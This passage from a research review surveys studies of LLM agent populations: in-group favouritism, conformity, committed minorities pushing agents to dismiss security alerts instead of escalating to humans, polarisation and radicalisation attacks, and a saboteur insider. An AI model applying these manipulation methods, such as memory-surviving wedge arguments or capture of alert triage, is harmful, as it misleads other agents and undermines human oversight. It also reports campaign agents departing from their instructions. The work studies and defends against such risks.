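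An invitation from the richest other group changed the results on the weaker models. All agents on GPT-4o mini accepted, as did 93% on GPT-4o and about half on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.1. On six stronger models, including Terra and o3, at most 3% accepted. The Claude models also refused almost every time. Chen points out that the models that resist invitations are the ones with the strongest history effect, so the record that makes agents favour insiders may also protect the group against recruiters.

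Agents that did change groups quickly adopted the new label. When choosing between a stranger from the old group and one from the new, they favoured the new group on fourteen models, by as much as 9.8 points on Terra. Among the strong models, Luna and o3 kept rewarding members of the old group who had been generous to them, whereas Terra favoured the new group even over those members. No model punished agents for leaving, but on eleven models the new group gave newcomers about one point and established members about nine.

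### A single member's misconduct

Publicising one member's bad behaviour might be an easier way to damage a group. Chen tested a version of this by having an insider win a tournament, lose everything or get caught cheating during the five scripted rounds.

Agents gave the cheat no points afterwards on fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models, but their treatment of other insiders changed by less than one point on fourteen models. So a single scandal did not turn agents against their group the way five rounds of betrayal did.

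It did affect what they said about the group. Agents on all fifteen models reported less pride, and on eight of them the share who would mention their group unprompted fell from at least 94% to no more than 29%. On fourteen models, nearly all agents gave up a point to disown the cheat publicly. Among the Claude models, 100% of Haiku agents did so, compared with 12% of Sonnet agents and none of the Opus agents.

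Chen predicted that if the tournament winner shared the prize, agents would take this as evidence of how their group behaves and treat other insiders better, but agents did not treat them better. The proposed explanation is that one act changes an individual's reputation, while a group norm takes repeated behaviour to establish. This fits the results for scandals and for the number of rounds, but it came after the prediction had failed, so it needs its own test. An experiment that varied how many members cheat, and how often, would show how many incidents it takes before agents blame the group.

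### Repairing a betrayal

After five rounds of betrayal, Chen compared four possible events in round 16. Nothing happened, the two offenders apologised, they returned the points, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. The table shows group identification in round 30, where a negative score means that the agent identified more with the other group:

| Model | Nothing | Apology | Points returned | Reprimand |
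|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −2.6 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.1 | +1.0 | +2.5 | +3.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −0.9 |

The agents had barely recovered after fifteen rounds without an intervention. A reprimand worked better than the other interventions on fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models, and it also repaired the damage from betrayal on the Claude models. On Terra, favouritism towards insiders was 2.3 points with no intervention, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the return of the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. But identification on GPT-4o and Astra stayed below zero even after a reprimand, so the repair was incomplete.

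Chen expected this order because the agent learns from a reprimand what its group considers acceptable, whereas an apology comes only from the two offenders. A simpler explanation is that a reprimand means the rest of the group, who had gone along with the mistreatment, have changed sides. Testing a reprimand from agents who had known nothing about the betrayal would help distinguish the two explanations.

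The group's reaction to the cheating scandal also affected how agents responded. When the other members condemned the cheat, pride ratings recovered most of the way on several strong models, and GPT-4.1 agents became less likely to pay to disown the cheat (67%, down from 100%). When the group excused the cheat, the share who paid fell to 44% on GPT-4.1 and 8% on o3, although identification with the group dropped further on most models. Agents on these models followed the group's view on punishment even as they rated the group lower.

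None of the repairs restored giving to the offenders themselves. With the strong models, victims still gave the offenders almost nothing in round 30, whether the offenders had apologised, returned the points or received a reprimand.

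## How small biases add up in large populations, second half of 2026

Chen's agents continued whatever pattern of treatment they found in their logs. When every agent in a population does this, each choice influences later ones, so one agent's slight bias may fade, spread to everyone or help to divide the population. In Lee's simulation, for example, small differences in treatment grew into unequal trust over 500 turns. Most research on this feedback concerns words and opinions, where it is easier to measure than in how agents treat groups.

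### A shared preference that no agent starts with

The simplest example is the naming game from the debate over data leakage, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same word. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; final version in Science Advances, 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli gave 24 agents a choice of ten letters and a memory of their last five encounters. With three of the four models, the whole population was using the same letter by round 15. All ten letters were equally good, but populations settled on some much more often than others.

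To find out why, the researchers limited the choice to the letters Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents that had not yet played chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. The bias appeared only when agents had a mixed history. For example, an agent that had played both letters and failed to match each time switched to M 85% of the time if its latest partner had played M, but switched to Q only 45% of the time if that partner had played Q. By the third encounter, agents chose M about 56% of the time. Later partners therefore encountered M more often, which made M more likely to win.

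Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias among individually unbiased agents. More exactly, the agents had a bias that couldn't be revealed by testing them with an empty memory. An evaluator who gave a single agent a range of invented histories would have found it. GPT-6 Astra likewise looked fair in Chen's experiments until it saw others take sides.

### Larger populations leave less to luck

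In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (PNAS, August 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied how the number of agents affects the result. They used eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded, and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters has only 1,365 possible memory states. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in every state, then ran the simulations from these tables. This let them simulate thousands of agents without calling a language model for every move. They checked that the tables gave nearly the same results as direct runs.

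Interaction sometimes amplified a preference that agents already had, such as one for "Mexican" over "American". In other cases it created a preference among neutral agents or reversed an existing one. For example, a single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more leaned towards "gay".

GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African" before they interacted. The table shows how often populations of different sizes settled on "African":

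| Number of agents | Settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small population, but luck averages out in a large one, so even a slight bias in how agents respond to their histories is enough to decide the outcome. A simple majority vote shows the same effect. If each voter independently picks A with a probability of 51%, A wins about 51.5% of the time with three voters and about 98% of the time with 10,001.

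The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents (Llama with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ with "Black" and "White"). Populations of QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences. A trial with ten agents may therefore be a poor guide to how a system with thousands will behave.

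In these experiments, however, the agents only chose words, and they were not told what the words would be used for. A population's choice of "African" does not show that it would treat Africans better. Each population ran on a single model, and any agent could meet any other. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what individuals prefer and what the group chooses, whether or not the choice harms anyone.

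### When agents follow the majority against their own view

The agents in the naming game only saw their own encounters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, instead showed agents what everyone else currently thought. In populations of 50, one agent at a time saw all the other opinions and chose between two positions, A and B. Across nine models and 100 pairs of positions, almost all the results fitted one formula:

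probability of choosing A = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the balance of opinion, from −1 (everyone supports B) to +1 (everyone supports A), h is the agent's own leaning, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, a slight leaning towards A. In an evenly divided population, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time, so A gains support. But if 90% of the population already supports B, m is −0.8 and the agent chooses A only 6% of the time. B then keeps its majority, even though every agent leans towards A. If h were 0.5 instead, agents would choose A 23% of the time, which is more than the 10% who already support it, so A would grow and eventually win.

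A population can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the agents' own leaning is weak enough. By this measure, a population running on Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues call this state misaligned because it contradicts the model's usual leaning, though that leaning may not be the better view.

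### How many committed agents it takes

A committed minority is a set of agents that keep choosing one option whatever the others do. When Ashery and colleagues added such agents to populations that had already agreed on a letter, the share needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In experiments with people, it was about 25%. The 2% figure means about one agent in 48, in a population whose agents remembered only three encounters. A letter that the population would have favoured anyway was harder to replace.

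De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed agents to a population of 50 Gemma agents choosing between gender self-identification and classification by biological sex. The population switched positions and kept the new one after the committed agents left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, the population returned to its original position even after exposure to 225 committed agents. De Marzo and colleagues warn of "small numbers of adversarial agents" in their abstract, but the 35 committed agents in the gender test made up 41% of the 85 agents present.

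### Forecasting capture

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) studied a task closer to real work. Twelve agents running on Llama 3.1 8B received the same security alert and repeatedly met in pairs. Each agent chose to escalate the alert to a human or dismiss it, earning 100 points for matching its partner and losing 50 for differing. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with committed ones that always dismissed it. They counted the population as captured when at least 75% of the honest agents had most recently chosen to dismiss, at the end of three rounds in a row.

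Tests of single agents were misleading even before any committed agents were present. Two of the alerts differed only in a minor log record, which was missing in the first and late in the second. Single agents dismissed the first alert 39% of the time and the second 34% of the time, but agents in a population dismissed the first about 26% of the time and the second about 54%.

Magistrali and Shani therefore based their forecast on how agents behaved in a healthy population. From the quiet rounds, they calculated the average probability that an agent would dismiss the alert after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of its last five partners had done so. They then estimated what agents would see during an attack. If honest agents dismiss at a rate m, and k of the N agents are committed, then:

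share of dismissals an agent sees = [(N − k) × m + k] ÷ N

With 12 agents, four of them committed, and m at 0.65, this share is (8 × 0.65 + 4) ÷ 12, or about 0.77. From that share they calculated how many dismissals an agent would typically remember, and how likely that agent would then be to dismiss the alert. The forecast is the value of m at which this likelihood equals m.

| Committed agents out of 12 | Forecast dismissal rate | Measured dismissal rate |
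|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The researchers made these forecasts before the runs, and all three were within one percentage point of the results. But the test was fairly easy, since guessing 65% every time would have missed by only 2.9 points on average. For populations of up to 48 agents, the forecasts were within five points but usually too high.

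These figures are for the average dismissal rate, and capture was much less regular. There were four runs of 20 rounds for each number of committed agents from one to six, and the populations captured numbered 0, 0, 2, 4, 2 and 4 respectively. That is too few runs to identify a threshold. In a longer test with six committed agents, all eight populations were captured within 60 rounds.

Some captures were probably due to chance. One of eight populations without committed agents also met the criterion, as did three of eight in another set. The honest agents already dismissed this alert more than half the time, so a run of chance dismissals could take a group of twelve past 75%. None of the ten larger populations without committed agents met the criterion.

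The ambiguity of the alert also mattered a lot. When an explicit rule barred agents from dismissing the alert if a required record was missing, honest agents working alongside six committed agents that gave no reasons dismissed it only 1.1% of the time. The rate rose to 4.9% when the committed agents gave reasons, but no population was captured. A clear rule may protect a population better than a general instruction to use good judgement, at least with this model.

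Letting agents read each other's reasons gave mixed results. With one alert and three committed agents, it prevented the 21-point rise in dismissals that otherwise followed the attack, but it had raised dismissals from 26% to 43% before the attack. With the other alert, populations that saw genuine reasons were captured sooner than populations that saw random words of the same length.

After the researchers replaced six committed agents with new honest ones, the average dismissal rate returned to about 53%, close to its starting level, whether the attack had lasted 5 rounds or 30. De Marzo and colleagues' Gemma populations, by contrast, had stayed on the new side. The difference may be due to how sharply agents respond to each other. In the formula above, a population can get stuck only if β is above 1. Magistrali and Shani estimated the corresponding limit at 0.90, at which the population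 would return to a single resting point. The uncertainty range is 0.78 to 1.02, so a lasting capture remains possible. They also tested only one model and one kind of task.

### Bad agreement, camps and hostility

A captured population has converged on a bad consensus, which is different from being divided. Suppose twelve agents review security alerts. If all twelve dismiss a real attack, they agree on a wrong answer and may get along well. If six always escalate and six always dismiss, they have split into camps but may still share evidence and treat each other fairly. They become hostile if one side starts insulting the other, hiding evidence from it or trying to have its members removed.

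Evidence that a committed minority can win over a population does not show that it can divide one. Conformity may even make division less likely, because agents that follow the majority tend to end up on the same side. Campaigns meant to raise polarisation try to push agents apart, so they need to be tested separately.

The average opinion alone can't show whether a population is divided. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) asked each agent the same question five times per round and used its average answer, from −1 to +1, as its opinion. The average across 32 agents is close to zero if all of them are undecided, which El and colleagues call indifference. It is also zero if 16 are certain of one answer and 16 of the other, which they call polarisation.

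The researchers ran 9,600 communities of agents on four small models, using mathematics problems and political statements. Each agent received messages from "friendly" and "unfriendly" connections in separate inboxes. Most communities started out indifferent and became more convinced over eight rounds. Friendly messages attracted agents more strongly than unfriendly messages repelled them, which favours consensus over lasting camps. On the mathematics problems, agents with the right answer also had the most influence, so discussion improved accuracy on average. But the researchers assigned the friendly and unfriendly connections and kept them fixed, so agents could not form new unfriendly ones.

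### A model in which trust can change

*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, an October 2026 preprint by Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, describes populations of agents whose trust in one another changes as they talk. The agents are modelled with equations instead of language models. Each has 30 numbers that determine its opinions, a distrust score for every other agent, and a measure of how uncertain it is about each of these.

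An issue is also a list of 30 numbers. The agent multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. It answers yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative. Two agents can therefore agree on some issues and disagree on others.

At each step, one agent states its opinion on an issue and another listens. Let a be the probability, in the listener's view, that the statement is right, and d the probability that the speaker is unreliable, meaning that it reports the opposite of the truth. The listener then expects to hear this statement with probability:

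Z = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d

If a is 0.9 and d is 0.1, Z is 0.82 and the listener changes little. If a is only 0.1 and d is still 0.1, a trusted speaker has said something that seems wrong, and Z falls to 0.18. The listener then becomes less sure of its own opinion and trusts the speaker less, with the larger change in whichever it was less certain about. In general, a listener trusts a speaker more after they agree and less after they disagree. A listener that already distrusts the speaker moves its opinion away from whatever the speaker says.

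Prejudice enters through the listener's sense of agreement. The researchers give every agent one of two arbitrary labels, and a prejudiced listener calculates:

perceived agreement = actual agreement + b if the labels match, or − b if they differ

Suppose a listener mildly disagrees with a statement (−0.3) and b is 0.5. The listener treats the statement as agreement (+0.2) if it comes from an insider, so trust rises, and as strong disagreement (−0.8) if it comes from an outsider, so trust falls. A negative b would favour outsiders.

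### Which divisions result

Caticha and colleagues identify the state of a population by looking at every pair of agents. They measure how similar the pair's opinions are and how much the two trust each other, each on a scale from −1 to +1, and record whether their labels match (+1) or differ (−1). They then multiply these three values two at a time and average each product over all pairs of agents. For example, the average of trust × label is 1 if all agents fully trust those with the same label and fully distrust those with a different one.

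The result depends on the strength of the prejudice and on how many agents have it:

| Prejudice | Resulting state | Trust × label | Opinion × label | Opinion × trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Two camps unrelated to the labels | About 0 | About 0 | Positive |
| For insiders, in most agents | Two camps that follow the labels | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| For insiders, strong but only in some agents | Trust follows the labels, opinions do not | Positive | About 0 | Positive |
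| For outsiders, in many agents | Distrust within groups, no stable camps | Negative | About 0 | About 0 |

An operator who checks only whether the two groups hold different opinions could easily miss the third state. In one example, half the agents had a strong prejudice, but the average of opinion × label was only 0.03. That average barely changed when the simulation ran 2,000 times longer.

The first state is more surprising, because populations of 400 agents split into two camps that distrusted each other even without any prejudice. Prejudice affects where the dividing line runs in this model, but hiding group labels would not be enough to prevent a split.

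The split depends on strong assumptions, however. Distrust scores start at random, so about half of the relationships begin with some distrust, and agents learn the opposite of what a distrusted speaker says. When the researchers made many agents more inclined to agree with everyone, the population reached consensus instead. Lei and colleagues found that language models often accept a peer's answer even when it is wrong, so real agent populations may be closer to the consensus case.

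The model also doesn't include hostility. Distrust means expecting another agent's statements to be misleading, and no agent can insult, punish or exclude anyone.

### How far the model fits real language models

Caticha and colleagues tested the learning rule on one language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In the first experiment, Luna read six invented records on a question such as which of two canal locks opened first. It then read the conclusion of an analyst who had answered between 0 and 20 of the last 20 questions correctly. The researchers measured how far the analyst had shifted Luna's opinion by adding records until Luna changed its answer. The shift was in the direction the rule predicted in 94.7% of 550 measurements, and its size had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the prediction.

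In the second experiment, Luna estimated how likely another agent's judgement was to be sound, before and after a new message from that agent. Trust changed in the predicted direction in 86.0% of 712 measurements, with a correlation of 0.85.

This is good evidence that Luna adjusts opinions and trust roughly as the rule predicts. But moving away from an analyst who has been wrong 20 times out of 20 is sensible, and it doesn't show that Luna would treat an ordinary outsider the same way. Neither experiment included group labels, so the prejudice term remains untested on language models. The four collective states come only from simulations of the equations, and Caticha and colleagues propose testing populations of language-model agents as the first step for future work.

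## Messages meant to divide agents, second half of 2026

A campaign to divide agents needs at least two sides, but the committed agents that overturned conventions or dismissed security alerts all pushed for a single answer. In several 2026 studies, agents received messages meant to make their opinions more extreme or to stop them from agreeing. Some of these campaigns widened disagreement and others narrowed it, but none of the studies gave the agents group labels.

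### Strengthening both sides at once

In *GraphWake*, Bu, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest to a wedge campaign by strengthening opposing views within the same community. They rebuilt eight Moltbook discussions from records that Feng and colleagues had collected, giving each agent the persona and history of a real participant. Each community had 30 to 50 agents and ran for five rounds. The topics were philosophical, such as whether consciousness is a hard problem and what an agent means when it says it "wants" something.

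The attacker targeted 10% of the agents, or about three to five in each community. In round 1, one of the twelve posts each target read was an argument for a view the target already held. In rounds 2 to 5, the attacker opened public discussions that led the targets to repeat the arguments they had stored in memory. Other agents could then read those arguments and pass them on. The attacker never changed the agents' prompts. The program also showed every agent about the same number of posts for each position, so a one-sided feed can't explain the results.

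Bu and colleagues compared these communities with identical ones that nobody attacked. They tested all 48 combinations of eight discussions, two models and three memory systems, and ran each condition 20 times. Another language model scored how strongly each agent supported or opposed each position, from −1 to 1. The variance of these scores averaged 0.146 with the attack and 0.098 without it.

Variance can rise because a few agents become eccentric, so the team also used an index of how far a community has separated into camps. For each position, agents with positive scores form one camp and agents with negative scores form the other:

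index = share in favour × share against × (share in favour + share against) × gap between the camps' average opinions

The index is highest when the camps are equal in size, far apart, and leave nobody neutral:

| In favour | Against | Neutral | Camps' average opinions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | +0.4 and −0.4 | 0.200 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | +0.4 and −0.4 | 0.128 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | +0.4 and −0.4 | 0.102 |

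In the top row, for example, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.8. The largest possible value is 0.5. The attack raised the average index from 0.130 to 0.213, and both measures rose in 44 of the 48 cases. The cases share discussions and models, so they are not independent, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce so many increases.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the average index and the average variance are inconsistent. Variance is lowest for a given index when the agents split into two equal camps with none neutral. To reach an index of 0.213, those camps would need average opinions of about +0.43 and −0.43, which means a variance of at least 0.18. The reported variance is only 0.146, and averaging over many cases can't explain the difference. Bu and colleagues may have calculated one of the measures differently from the formula they print.

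### How the disagreement spread

Most of the increase came from agents the attacker had never targeted. This is partly because they made up 90% of each community, but their opinions also moved outside the range seen in communities without an attack.

A further test gives better evidence that the arguments spread from agent to agent. The team reran two of the discussions and hid everything the targets wrote from the other agents. The camp index was almost the same as without an attack (0.028 with the attack and 0.024 without it in one discussion, 0.053 and 0.052 in the other). Variance in the second discussion was still somewhat higher with the attack (0.155) than without it (0.124), so hiding the targets' posts may not have removed the whole effect.

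Bu and colleagues don't report a condition that keeps the attacker's public discussions but omits the earlier arguments. New threads on a divisive question might make agents state their views more sharply even without those arguments. Including this condition would show how much of the increase depends on choosing targets and strengthening their existing beliefs.

Targeting more agents didn't reliably help the attacker. In one comparison, as the share of agents targeted grew from 5% to 20%, the index rose from 0.059 to 0.081, then fell to 0.056. Bu and colleagues suggest that extra targets can make one camp too dominant, which lowers the index, as the 80/20 split does in the table. The amount each agent read had a more consistent effect. With 10% of the agents targeted, variance rose from 0.071 when agents read one post at a time to 0.136 when they read twelve.

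The attack also depended on the agents' memory systems, which rewrite what an agent has read before storing it and could easily have dropped an outsider's argument. On average, an unbroken stretch containing 85% of the attacker's text survived this rewriting, compared with 38% for arguments the attacker had not adapted to survive it. Rewording posts before agents read them weakened the attack. Filtering out unnatural text worked less well because the arguments were ordinary sentences.

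"Camps" may be too strong a word for the groups that formed. The three positions on what an agent "wants" were that introspection can't settle whether a want is genuine, that consistent behaviour can justify treating it as a preference, and that agents can act on preferences without metaphysical proof. A reasonable agent could accept all three. The index counts supporters and opponents of each position separately, so it can rise without the community splitting into two sides that disagree about everything. The measurements did not cover insults, refusals to cooperate or attempts to exclude anyone.

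The choice of questions probably also helped the attacker, because none has an established answer. Bu and colleagues point to earlier work in which agents tended to converge on known facts even when they started with conflicting beliefs. All the agents in a community also ran on the same model, unlike those on a real platform.

### Taking over members on both sides

Bu and colleagues took their variance measure from *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026), which studied a more direct attack in June. In that study, agents write posts for their followers, and each has an opinion from −1 to 1, a level of stubbornness and a level of activity. The attacker takes over a few agents and moves each one to the extreme it already leans towards. These agents then post more and are less swayed by others. In one strategy, the attacker takes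 over agents alternately from communities that lean in opposite directions, so both sides gain manipulators.

A small number of well-placed manipulators noticeably increased polarisation, but the polarisation measure includes the manipulators themselves, so part of the increase would occur even if they persuaded no one. In a population of 100 undecided agents, setting five to +1 and five to −1 raises the variance from 0 to 0.10 even if the other 90 ignore them. Measuring polarisation only among the other agents would isolate the manipulators' influence.

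Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also tested two kinds of defence: assigning some agents to argue against the manipulators, and changing what agents saw, whom they were connected to and how active they were. Both reduced polarisation, but generally not to the level seen without manipulators. The researchers consider the network changes more practical, because the opposing agents usually had to be unrealistically strong to have much effect.

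### Pushing one agent towards extremes

Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, measured feelings towards opponents and stated willingness to use violence, but they studied pairs of agents, not a population. Both agents in each pair ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. One agent, the target, played one of 3,309 people, each based on a respondent to a large American survey. The other, the influencer, tried to make the target's beliefs more extreme over a 30-turn conversation.

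The influencer worked either on a belief that mattered to the target or on one that didn't. In matched control conversations, it discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the researchers asked the target:

- how important the belief was;
- how warmly it felt towards the belief's supporters and opponents, from 0 to 100;
- how much money and time it would give to the cause;
- whether it would join a protest that might turn violent, or go to war for the belief.

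The target's answers became more extreme than in the control conversations for both kinds of belief, and more so when the belief already mattered. To measure the gap, Seckin and colleagues calculated:

gap = (important belief, pushed − important belief, control) − (unimportant belief, pushed − unimportant belief, control)

Suppose the influencer raises a score from 40 in the control conversation to 70 for an important belief, and from 15 to 30 for an unimportant one. The increases are 30 and 15, so the gap is 15. The measured gap was above zero on all six measures and widened as the conversation went on. A repeat with another small model, Qwen3-8B, gave a similar pattern.

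The comparison between important and unimportant beliefs is somewhat unfair. The target chose its least important belief from a list of ten that included "violets are more appealing than roses" and "mountains are more inspiring than beaches", while the important beliefs concerned things like retirement, work and money troubles. The influencer's weaker results with the unimportant beliefs are hardly surprising, given how trivial the subjects were. A fairer test of whether existing commitment makes an agent easier to radicalise would compare two serious political issues, only one of which mattered to the target.

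Seckin and colleagues also report that the gap was positive from the start, which they attribute to the target's existing preference for the important belief. But that preference should also appear in the control conversations and cancel out in the formula. If the gap existed before any persuasion, the pushed and control conversations may have differed in some other way.

Another problem is that the influencer's instructions included extreme answers to several of the questions that the target would later be asked, while the control partner's instructions included neutral answers to them. A target could therefore score as radicalised by repeating an amount of money or number of hours that its partner had mentioned. Like the reassured residents in the virtual town, the control targets talked to a partner whose instructions might have calmed them down. An ordinary conversation about something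 else would be a better baseline.

### Spillover and hostility

Seckin and colleagues also asked the target about a related belief, to check that its answers weren't just drifting towards higher numbers. When the influencer pushed an important belief, answers about the related belief also became more extreme, while answers about the unimportant belief stayed comparatively low and stable. They conclude that the target's beliefs form a connected system through which radicalisation can spread.

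Some of the related beliefs are almost identical. In one pair, the first belief is that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being, and the second is that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness. It would be odd for an agent to become more extreme about only one of these. The test is evidence against the idea that every score rises regardless of the topic, but it would be more informative about connected beliefs if the two beliefs in each pair were less alike.

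The warmth scores also don't show whether the target came to dislike its opponents, because the researchers subtracted its warmth towards opponents from its warmth towards supporters. If warmth towards supporters rises from 70 to 90 while warmth towards opponents stays at 50, the difference doubles from 20 to 40 without any new hostility. Plotting the two ratings separately, as Brewer's distinction requires, would help.

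The questions about violence are closer to hostility. When the influencer pushed an unimportant belief, the target's willingness to join a violent protest fell at first, as it did in the control conversations. After about ten turns, it was slightly higher than in the control. Willingness to go to war rose more consistently, but the results changed when the researchers worded the question differently. The target could only talk about violence, since it had no opponent to attack and no real money to spend.

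In the version most relevant to a wedge campaign, the influencer concentrated on criticising the belief's opponents. This produced the largest time commitments and the greatest acceptance of violence, but a smaller difference in warmth towards supporters and opponents than the other approaches. The difference was smaller because of confusion about who the opponents were. In 4.3% of these conversations, the target felt warmer towards opponents than supporters, often because the influencer had mistakenly attacked the target's own belief. After the researchers removed these cases, the difference in warmth was about the same as when the influencer could choose its approach.

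An outsider who wants to create conflict would have to identify the sides correctly. This influencer sometimes failed to do that even with a single partner. In a large population with several overlapping disputes, a campaign run by similarly weak models could easily turn agents against the wrong people.

### What happens without a campaign

Agents' opinions drift even when nobody tries to influence them. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) separates this drift from the effect of a campaign by running every population with and without campaigns, using the same network, personas and starting opinions. Each population had 30 agents that read the written opinions of four others and then rewrote their own. Two campaign agents, a proponent and a challenger, could each send 250 messages over 25 rounds, and eight quiet rounds followed. A separate model later converted the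 written opinions into scores from −1 (rejects the claim) to +1 (accepts it).

The eight claims ranged from false to well supported. Without any campaign, average opinion moved by −0.15 on the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and by +0.15 on the claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child deaths. Variance in opinion also fell by 29% to 45% in all eight populations, whichever way the average moved. When both campaigns were active on the MMR claim, this drift accounted for about two fifths of the total change. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all of the change to the campaigns.

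The campaign agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, didn't always argue for their assigned side. In 97% of its messages on the MMR claim, the proponent argued that the claim was false, so both campaigns opposed it. In 58% of its messages on the benefits of vaccination, the challenger supported the claim it was supposed to attack. On the three contested claims and one about genetically modified food, both agents followed their instructions in 76% to 100% of messages.

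A rival society built on such a model would be poor at spreading well-known falsehoods, but this gives only limited protection, because messages meant to divide agents can instead use contested opinions or true reports.

### Competing campaigns brought agents closer together

In Nasim and Fay's experiment, two opposing campaigns did not divide the population. Every population that received a campaign ended up less polarised than the matching one without a campaign, for all eight claims and all four types of network. Nasim and Fay explain that a campaign gives the same argument to everyone it reaches and most influences the agents furthest from its position, which brings opinions closer together.

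The result also held when the researchers built a division into the network by creating two communities with different starting opinions and more links within each community than between them. On the claim that economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions, the variance between the communities fell from 0.20 to 0.13 without a campaign. Across the three claims tested in this network, campaigns usually reduced the variance between communities by another 0.05 to 0.08, while the variance within each community hardly changed. The campaigns therefore mainly reduced the difference between the communities, which an outsider trying to divide them would want to increase.

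This seems to contradict the result of Bu and colleagues, but the two kinds of campaign had different goals. Nasim and Fay's campaign agents each tried to win over the whole population and sent their messages to random recipients. The attacker in the GraphWake experiment gave each target support for its existing opinion. Winning over a population requires changing opponents' minds, but an attacker can divide it by making both sides more certain of the opinions they already hold.

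Other differences could matter too. Nasim and Fay started their agents with widely spread opinions, which left plenty of room for agreement, and had them reconsider those opinions every round. Sending each community arguments for its own side in this set-up would show whether the choice of messages explains the opposite results.

It is also unclear how long the effects last. Nasim and Fay write in their main text that no campaign's effect moved back towards zero during the quiet rounds, but in the appendix they report that the proponent's small gains on genetically modified food and the health effects of 5G disappeared in those rounds, while the challenger's effects persisted. Eight quiet rounds are too few to show whether the persistent effects would last in a long-running system.

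The timing of the campaigns mattered, though the evidence is weak. On the claim about growth and emissions, the proponent gained most when the two campaigns sent their messages at different times (0.15 when the proponent was early and the challenger late) and least when both were late (0.03). No pair of schedules was stable, because one side could always do better by switching. Most of these figures come from only eight runs, and the uncertainty range for the advantage of avoiding the other side's schedule just includes zero.

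### Extremists and one-sided campaigns

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, show why a matched baseline matters. (A different Chen ran the experiments on group histories.) They placed five agents with fixed extreme positions in populations of 104 and asked all the agents about voting, misinformation and other election issues on a seven-point scale. On average, answers moved towards the extremists by 2.8 to 2.9 points with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, but by only 0.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

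These changes are relative to a survey taken before the agents interacted, so they include any change that would have happened without extremists. This is a serious problem in a second scenario, a simulated financial crisis, where the average shift was 2.80 points with one extremist and 2.83 with either five or ten. One extremist may be enough to bring 103 other agents close to the top of the scale, or the agents might have panicked anyway after several rounds of discussing a banking collapse. Only a run without extremists could rule out the second explanation.

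The team did include such a run in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. Agents on GPT-5.5 cooperated 95.4% of the time without extremists (agents that always defect) and 83.0% with them. If five of the 104 agents always defected and the others didn't change, the rate would fall only to about 91% (0.954 × 99 ÷ 104), so the rest of the decline must come from the other agents. A few uncooperative agents can therefore make the others cooperate less, although here they did so through their moves in the game, not by turning groups against each other.

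All the extremists in a given scenario held the same position, so they pushed the population in one direction. They mostly failed to move the Claude population and ended up as a small group far from everyone else. An operator who measured division only by the distance between the extremists and the rest would therefore rate the most resistant population as the most divided.

A one-sided campaign can still widen the spread of opinions if it reaches only part of a population. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 civilians on a social platform and added 1,000 campaign accounts in half of the runs. In a campaign to reduce trust in public institutions, average trust on a scale from 0 to 10 fell by 0.34 points more than in matched runs without the campaign. The spread of opinions was 4.71 with the campaign and 3.87 without it.

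About half the civilians had contact with a campaign account, which may be why opinions spread out. But the civilians' beliefs changed by a formula that Olejnik and colleagues set in advance. A language model rated how persuasive and relevant each post was, and the program multiplied these ratings by other values, such as the reader's trust in the source. The experiment shows what that formula produces in a large network, but it can't show that the messages would divide agents that form their own opinions.

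### An insider who prevents agreement

An agent may be able to divide a small team without persuading anyone about the question the team is deciding. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied a malicious agent that joins a group as an ordinary member and tries to spoil its joint decision. In a game where three other agents had to settle on the same number, the insider reduced the share of successful games from 46% to 14%.
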